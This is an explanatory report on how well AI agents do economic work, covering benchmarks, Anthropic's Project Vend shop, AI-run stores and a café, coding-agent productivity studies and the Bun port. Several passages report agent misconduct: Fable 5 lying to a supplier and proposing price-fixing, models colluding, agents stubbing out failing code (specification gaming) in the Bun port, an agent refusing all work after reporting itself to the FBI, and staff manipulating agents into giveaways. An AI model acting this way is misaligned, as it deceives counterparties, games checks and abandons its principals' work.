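In February 2026, the best score on the RLI was about 4%, compared with 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents. The table summarises Brand and Burnham's comparison of the three benchmarks.

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts and refined to be hard for models |
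| Typical work | Design, video, 3D models | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Typical result | Images, video, audio, 3D files | Office documents | Text, in about 90% of tasks |
| Grading | Experts compare it with a professional's work | Experts compare it with a professional's work | An AI model checks it against a list of facts |

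Task length doesn't explain the gap very well. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower top score than GDPval, and within RLI, longer projects weren't harder for agents. The hours a project takes also reflect the kind of work involved. A set of 3D models and animations for a pair of earbuds took a professional 60 hours, and Brand and Burnham think such projects take so long because they involve many fiddly details. They add that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average RLI project.

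The type of file probably matters more. An agent can produce a spreadsheet by writing code and check it by reading the numbers back. A 3D model has to look right from every side, which an agent can confirm only by rendering it and examining the pictures. Brand and Burnham note that AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text.

Grading explains little of the difference between RLI and GDPval scores, because experts on both benchmarks compare the agent's work with a person's and count a tie as a success. GDPval's 74% success rate consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. APEX-Agents instead uses an AI grader, which only has to check facts. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes for RLI but abandoned them because a design could meet every listed requirement and still look amateurish.

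The choice of tasks also affects the scores. RLI leaves out content writing because AI is good at it, while much of GDPval is writing and research. About 5% of GDPval tasks also assume a date that has now passed, which can make them easier. For example, one asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

### Why completing tasks is not the same as doing a job

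Brand and Burnham doubt that a perfect score would mean the end of an occupation, because the tasks are so self-contained. Even the APEX-Agents tasks, which come with messy files, specify exactly what the agent should produce.

This is less of a problem for RLI than for the other two, because freelancers do start with little knowledge of the client's business. But they also have to find clients, agree on a price, clarify briefs, and revise work the client dislikes. Suppose a designer spends 25 hours of a 40-hour week on projects and 15 hours on everything else. If an agent did all the project work instantly, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 40/15, or about 2.7. The designer could then serve more clients, but the agent could not run the business alone.

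Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to think the difference between tasks and jobs may eventually disappear. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but those people could learn other work that calculators couldn't do. An AI system that could do all current remote work, rather than only the test projects it had learned, would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs too.

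That is plausible for a system that can do everything in the index, but much less plausible for one that completes 15.8% of it. Today's agents can do some difficult projects and fail at some easy ones, so success at one kind of work is poor evidence that they could learn another. Mazeika and colleagues also concede that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at work outside the index, such as tutoring or managing a project.

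### What partly finished work is worth

The automation rate could also make agents look less useful than they are. It gives no credit for partial work. An apartment design with one misplaced wall counts the same as an empty folder, even though a professional might fix the wall in ten minutes and save two days of work.

Suppose a designer gives an agent a project that would take 11.5 hours by hand, the RLI median, and spends 20 minutes checking the result. Fable 5 gets it right 15.8% of the time. If the designer could repair another 40% of the results in four hours each and had to start again on the rest, the average project would take

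0.33 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.442 × 11.5 ≈ 7.0 hours

The designer would save 39% of the time even though the agent's automation rate is only 15.8%. But the 40% is a made-up figure, and the index doesn't record how long repairs would take. Some failed work is also useless as a starting point. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture looked almost finished, but a designer would still have had to build the 3D model.

RLI has a second measure, which gives credit for partial progress. Judges compare two agents' results for the same project and choose the one closer to acceptable. The researchers turn these choices into Elo ratings, like those used in chess, and set the professionals' rating at 1,000. At launch, Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. The 98-point gap means Manus would win about 64% of their comparisons, even though both agents failed at almost every project. But a rating can't show how many hours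 either agent would save a professional.

Upwork tested more directly how human help affects agents. Lewis Silkin's *In demand skills 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of Upwork's report, says that agents working alone completed only a limited share of even simple tasks. They did significantly better with human help, and better still when people stepped in several times. Upwork makes money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with what happened when researchers told agents to change strategy on PostTrainBench.

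The cost of failed attempts partly offsets these gains. Mazeika and colleagues estimate how much AI could reduce the total cost of the 240 projects if each one went to the cheapest worker who could do it, human or AI. They count only the cost of the AI's successful attempts, but a real client doesn't know beforehand which attempts will succeed and has to pay for the failures too. In 2025 this hardly mattered, because an attempt cost $2.34 on average. If an attempt by Fable 5 cost $100, which is within its $150 limit, then at a success rate of 15.8% each accepted result would cost about $633, which is as much as the professionals charged on average and doesn't include the cost of checking the work.

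Partial help can also be valuable to people who would never have hired a professional. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed over 800,000 messages from ChatGPT users in the United States and found that 16.8% of work-related messages were about tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a small-business owner might ask for help with a contract. A contract that is mediocre by a lawyer's standards may still be better than none, although the owner may not be able to tell whether it has a serious mistake.

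OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. If agents were mainly replacing freelancers, one might expect the AI-related projects that clients post to get smaller, so this suggests that many clients are paying people to work with AI. But clients may be more likely to mention AI when a project is large, and both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers.

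How strict the standard should be depends on who receives the work. A designer can use a flawed draft, so the automation rate understates how much an agent could help designers. A client usually can't repair a faulty 3D model and pays a designer to avoid having to.

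## A shop run by an AI agent: Project Vend

The Remote Labor Index leaves out conversation with clients and any work whose results take time to appear. Both are a large part of running a shop. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes what happened.

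### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, send emails and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It also kept notes, such as records of its cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

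People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee when Claudius emailed them. Although the customers were real, the staff also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose emails never reached the outside world.

Claudius was good at finding products. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It refused to sell harmful items, and it started taking pre-orders after an employee suggested the idea. But it was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

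The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. One employee jokingly asked for one, others then wanted them too, and Claudius bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into giving discounts and free goods. One asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A discount that large can wipe out a small shop's margin. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50, taking 25% off turns a 50-cent profit into a loss of about 12 cents.

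The oddest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it repeatedly emailed Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which someone had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

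### What helped in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), from December, reports much better results. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, neither of which had any special training as a shopkeeper. Anthropic and Andon Labs changed several other things:

- The stock list always showed what Claudius had paid for each item.
- Claudius got a system for keeping track of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering.
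- Its instructions made it research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive and set sales targets.
- A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts.

The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the required research among the changes that helped most. It raised prices and lengthened the promised waits, but made both more realistic. Clothius also helped, probably because the agents then had clearly separate jobs.

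The chief executive, Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it arrived. But it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct. The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night.

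It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools, the instructions and the customers' behavior changed too. Anthropic admits that its staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

### Customers who look for weaknesses

Staff also tried other tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, staff persuaded Claudius that one of them, Mihir, had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Cash.

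Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the agent. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters got it to give away its entire stock.

Anthropic thinks many of these failures come from training models to be helpful, which makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Better instructions reduced the unwise discounts. But a customer whose story fails can try another without penalty. If an agent resists 99% of attempts, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably higher, since people repeat and share the tricks that work.

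People also fall for scams. Few shopkeepers face a newsroom that is trying to ruin them, and an agent in an ordinary office would have an easier time. But a business open to the public can't choose its customers, and an agent that many businesses use would have the same weakness in all of them.

### A store and a café

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with sales of over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 the company moved on to full-sized businesses, with a store in San Francisco called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm.

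Luna, an agent running on Claude, manages the store. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the products and prices, and interviewed and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that human staff signed the lease and helped with permits, and that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee who could come in at the last minute.

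According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), about $60,000 of the $100,000 was left after five months. The store had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model had cost about the same. Even if the takings went back into the budget, Luna spent only about $60,000. The model and five months' rent ($37,500) would account for about $57,500 of that, leaving about $2,500 for stock, furnishings and two people's wages. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of the costs separately, and the real loss is probably well over $40,000.

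Luna is partly to blame for the losses. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the book normally costs $25, and etailment reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. But sales of $4,000 a month would not cover the rent even if the stock were free. A human manager might also have lost money in that location, but nobody ran a second store with a human manager for comparison. The founders never expected the business to be profitable.

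The café's agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff thought they would explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that by early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

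Business had not picked up by November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account, gives one reason. Mona, by then running on a newer OpenAI model, had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste. People now come in at lunchtime, find nothing to eat except a wrapped chocolate ball, and leave. A manager who was there would notice this quickly, but Mona works largely from records, where unsold pastries are much easier to find than customers who bought nothing.

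### What the simulation leaves out

Andon Labs had tested agents on a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, before it tried real businesses. Early agents sometimes lost track of the task completely. The Decoder describes one that tried to report its own business to the FBI and then refused to do anything else, on the grounds that it was now a law enforcement matter.

Agents in the current version, Vending-Bench 2, start with $500 and run the business for a simulated year. They deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6's balance was about 13% of that. The human figure is a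 calculation, not the result of a person playing the game.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a higher balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in August, but in that version three models ran competing machines, so the figures are not directly comparable. New models have not always done better than their predecessors. In May, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. According to a post relayed in Backlist's *Claude Opus 4.8's system card explains why it's worse on Vending-Bench*, one reason was that Opus 4.8 coped badly with other agents that tried to exploit it.

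A programmer can put a dishonest supplier into a simulation, but only with tricks the programmer has thought of. Anthropic's staff kept inventing new ones, and it is hard to imagine anyone scripting the onion contract or the disputed election. The programmer also has to assume how many people will want to buy, whereas a real business has to attract customers, which the store and the café struggled to do.

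The simulation also leaves out the law, and this can raise a model's score. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and that it was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. In the August competition, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Price-fixing can make money in a simulation, but a real shop could be taken to court for it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models made more profit in the company's tests. Some of the difference between two models' balances may therefore reflect ruthlessness rather than skill at running a business.

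### How an agent learns on the job

A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so an agent that runs a shop for six months has to keep anything it learns in its context or its notes. A lesson is useful only if the agent writes it down, finds it again at the right moment and acts on it.

Luna failed at the second step. It wrote an attendance policy for the store's employees, then lost track of it while one of them came late to 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) recounts that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for existing policies. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and human staff reviewed and carried out the decision. The policy was already in Luna's notes, so more storage would not have helped. Claudius failed at the third step when it agreed to end the discounts but soon resumed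 them.

People, rather than Claudius, learned many of the lessons that lasted in Project Vend. They noticed that Claudius quoted prices without checking them, and they changed its instructions and tools. Anthropic compares the new procedures to institutional memory, which is fair, but a new human manager would have written some of them without help.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this limitation will hold back the economic use of AI. He thinks people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements. A model may be better than a new employee on the first day, but the employee keeps improving. Patel compares relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending away each student who makes a mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong, a method that wouldn't teach anyone to play,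 however good the notes were.

The usual reply is that a model may not need to learn the way people do. A long enough context could hold months of work, and better software could retrieve the relevant notes when the model needs them. Developers could also train models further on the work. Anthropic proposed versions of all three after the first phase, including training that rewards sound business decisions.

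*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offers a way to test both positions. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, mathematics and games, and agents can work on each for at least 12 hours. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. An agent can run its own tests without limit and submit its work to a separate judge, which scores the work on hidden tests and returns feedback. Five models each attempted every task three times.

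All five kept improving during the 12 hours. Averaged over the tasks, their scores followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score after t hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time the agent takes to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the score rises around that time. An agent with an S_max of 60, a t_mid of two hours and a β of 1 would score 30 after two hours, 51 after twelve and 55 after twenty-four, so the second twelve hours would add only four points.

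The curve fits very closely, but three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, and progress on single tasks is much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The comparison with restarts is better evidence about learning, because an agent that makes many attempts will raise its best score by luck even if it learns nothing. ByteDance Seed found that agents did better when they kept their experience than when they restarted several times, and that a longer context helped them retain what they had learned. It also estimates that the learning speed of new models has doubled about every three months since September 2025.

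This is good evidence against the strongest version of Patel's argument. Agents with fixed weights can learn from experience over a working day, and in a smaller set of runs they kept improving for up to 72 hours. It is much weaker evidence about jobs that last for months. A simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 takes many millions of tokens, while the largest context setting in *EdgeBench* was one million. *EdgeBench* also counts the best score so far, so an agent's score wouldn't drop if it found a good method and then forgot it, as Claudius did with its pricing plan. And each run ends when its task does, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a lesson from one project would help with the next.

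The tasks also come with much better feedback than most jobs. *EdgeBench* was built to provide it, whereas the people who walked out of the Stockholm café gave no score. Even detailed criticism isn't always enough, since the agents in the shadow evaluations mostly responded to reviewers by adding caveats.

Further training could make lessons permanent, but a café with ten purchases a day produces very little data to train on. A developer could pool the experience of thousands of businesses, so that every agent would learn from one agent's mistake with the eggs. Patel expects AI to become far more valuable once copies of a model can combine what they learn in different jobs. But the businesses would have to agree to share their records, and general lessons about running cafés would still not include the fact that this one has no stove.

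## Software firms that adopted coding agents

Most companies give agents to their existing employees, and few put an agent in charge of a business, as Andon Labs did with its store and café. Software companies were among the first to give employees agents, and their systems log every change to the code, so they have unusually good records of what happened next.

### A target of twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers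 and 196,212 pull requests.

Output doubled, but it took ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI, since everyone was under pressure to meet the target. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting an AI tool, while coworkers go from 20 to 24. The developer's output rose by a factor of 1.5 and the coworkers' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25.

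This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affects everyone at once, such as the target or a holiday. It also removes lasting differences between people, which matters because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The estimate can still be wrong if people start using AI and start working harder in the same month.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The study's main estimate is a combined gain of 46% by April 2026. Two other methods, which average over all the months since adoption, give gains of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% was not statistically significant. These methods may underestimate the gain, because they exclude the general rise in output in early 2026 from AI's effect even if AI caused it. AI very probably raised output at this company, but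 the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Engineers who have to produce more pull requests don't seem to have simply split their work into smaller ones, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI tends to write longer code, and He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

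Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern languages, so age may not explain the whole difference.

### Who reviews the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI.

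| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles about 310. The number that had no human review rose from 11 to 99, or 32% of the new total, which is nearly as many as the company used to handle altogether.

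Any harm to code quality has not shown up yet. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse, though, and don't detect code that works now but will be hard to change later. With three times as many pull requests, even a constant share of reverts would mean three times as many reverts.

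Human review also became slower. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, even after adjusting for their size.

The decline in human review may extend beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and found that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code rather than from reviewers treating such code differently.

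He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound on what an average company could have expected, because the company they studied wanted to use AI, had many new repositories and set no limit on spending. Its bill for the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A company with a fixed budget and a twenty-year-old codebase would probably gain less. The bound applies to the tools of that period, though, and newer agents could exceed it.

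### From code to released software

Merged code still needs more work before it becomes a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through to software release. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that take a task and return a finished pull request.

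The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. Using developers from the same year would have been risky, because many of them may have been using AI without leaving any trace. People also tend to try new tools when they are about to do a lot of work, so each developer from the earlier year had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding date. As a check, the researchers applied the method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects.

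The table gives the combined effect of all three generations at each stage.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These are averages of each developer's percentage gain, which can be much larger than the rise in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Less active developers gained more in percentage terms, so the 180% rise in commits overstates how much the total grew. The figure for releases also covers a much smaller group, because most developers had released nothing in the weeks before adoption and were excluded.

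The bottleneck formula can explain why the gain shrinks so much. As an illustration, suppose that writing code makes up 35% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The speed-up is then

1 / (0.65 + 0.35/2.8) ≈ 1.29

This is close to the measured 1.3 only because the 35% share is invented and was chosen to give a similar result. With the same share, even instant coding would raise the speed-up to only 1.54.

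Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula for how a gain passes from one stage to the next:

gain = [(1 − s) + s × k^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here, s is how much the next stage depends on the code it receives, k is the factor by which the amount of code grows, and σ measures how well extra code can substitute for human work such as reviewing. With σ at 0.5, this becomes the ordinary bottleneck formula. The estimated σ is 0.25, so extra code is an even poorer substitute than that formula assumes. With s at 0.35 and k at 2.8, the next stage gains 14.5%, and unlimited code would raise that gain only to 15.4%.

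The full model has several stages, and AI helps at more than one of them, so these figures are not predictions for releases. The calculation also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing and releasing it, which would loosen the limit.

The number of new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. MIT Sloan's September account of the research also reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, as the company with the doubling target does.

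### Why randomised trials became difficult

In both studies, developers chose whether to use AI. A randomised trial avoids this self-selection, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains why such trials have become hard to run.

METR's first trial, from early 2025, involved 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the result no longer describes current ones, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up, including those from Anthropic's staff. It is also consistent with the small gain that He and colleagues found in older repositories.

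METR began a larger trial in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time per task in either group.

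METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers, and that the true effect could be much larger than its estimates. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer leaves out three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 14% on the remaining seven.

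The technology publisher O'Reilly points out that the most enthusiastic users of AI will no longer work without it, so they can't serve as a control group in a randomized trial. A company's own records include the tasks and people that such a trial misses, but nobody assigned the tools at random. Current estimates therefore have to rely on one of these two imperfect methods.

### The port of Bun

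A project from May 2026 achieved far more than these averages suggest. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its developers wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents supervised by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

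At 250 working days a year, that is 750 days of engineering labour compared with 11, or nearly 70 times as much. Sumner, who made the estimate, has an interest in the result because Anthropic owns Bun and Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic has shipped the port inside Claude Code since June, and Willison found evidence of the unreleased version of Bun in his own copy.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked through all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning.

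Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point he wanted every part to compile, meaning the computer could turn it into a working program. The agents began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, a form of specification gaming. He told the reviewing agents to reject suspicious workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

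The task was unusually well suited to agents. The old program already defined exactly what the new one should do, and Sumner kept its structure. Bun also had over 60,000 tests written in neither Zig nor Rust, so they worked on both versions. The compiler caught thousands of other errors. The work could be divided by file, and the person in charge had written the original program. Nobody had to decide what customers wanted or persuade them to use something new.

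Coding and checking by machine made up almost the entire job, so by the bottleneck formula, little else could slow it down. Even so, writing the code took only about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Much of the remaining time went into getting the code to compile and pass the tests.

The tests missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One came from a check that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the instruction inside the check, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive. As a result, a feature for updating web pages during development worked in developers' test versions but broke in release versions. In early July, eight weeks after the merge, the new Bun was still publicly available only as a preview.

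The Bun example matters to the many other companies that would like to move old software to a newer language. But a company with few tests would first have to find out what the software does, including the odd behaviour its customers rely on.

### Whether companies have to reorganise first

Outside software, companies are adopting AI steadily, with little visible effect on profits so far. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, found that 40% of businesses with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies that were already benefiting could have made larger gains, but the unchanged share is no evidence that the benefits are spreading to more companies.

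The US Census Bureau asks a much broader range of firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the odds of a firm using AI kept growing at that pace, half of US firms would use it in a little over three years, though some might use it only for simple tasks such as drafting emails.

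The effect may be small because new technology raises productivity only after companies reorganise around it. He and colleagues compare their results with those of companies that bought computers from the 1970s to the 1990s. Those companies became more productive only once they had also changed their procedures, trained their staff and let more people make decisions. At the company they studied, the gain also grew over months of use. Managers who had written little code began to contribute more, and AI took over much of the reviewing.

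The growth in output over time is weaker evidence for the value of practice than it seems, because the models also improved during those months. Researchers tried to separate the two causes by looking for jumps in output after new models came out. They found an equally large jump after a made-up release date, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. If better models caused most of the growth, a company that adopts AI later might get much of the benefit immediately.

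Agents that could do a whole job might fit into a company as it is. Developers can already assign tasks to GitHub's agent as they would to a colleague. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the limit on output disappears if AI needs no human help at any stage. Newer tools have moved in that direction, with agents working alongside developers raising releases by 20%, compared with 10% for autocomplete.

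Today's agents don't do whole jobs. They open pull requests faster than people can review them, and someone has to decide which changes are safe to merge without review, so for now the case for reorganising is stronger. A more capable agent would remove some of this work, but a company would still have to decide what the agent may do without asking and who is responsible for its mistakes.

Firms may reorganise around coding agents faster than they did around computers. At the company with the doubling target, automated review overtook human review within months. New companies can also organise around agents from the start, since they have no old code or established procedures to change. But firms risk adopting new procedures before anyone knows how well they work, because faults in code that nobody has read may take years to appear.

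## Laboratory work, robots and driving

An AI agent working on software can edit a file and test the result without help. Work in a laboratory, home or car also needs something that acts on physical objects, either a machine the AI controls or a person who follows its advice.

### Beginners with an AI adviser

A trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 tested how much AI advice helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The researchers wanted to know whether AI makes laboratory skills easier to acquire, because these skills can be misused. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants received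 only safety training, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. This one-person difference is far too small to show that AI helps or hurts. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

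A later analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate for people with AI is 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been if more people had succeeded. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, so they probably got further even when they did not finish.

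Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in hand movements and judgments by eye, which video shows more directly than text. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the one task for which the researchers could check this.

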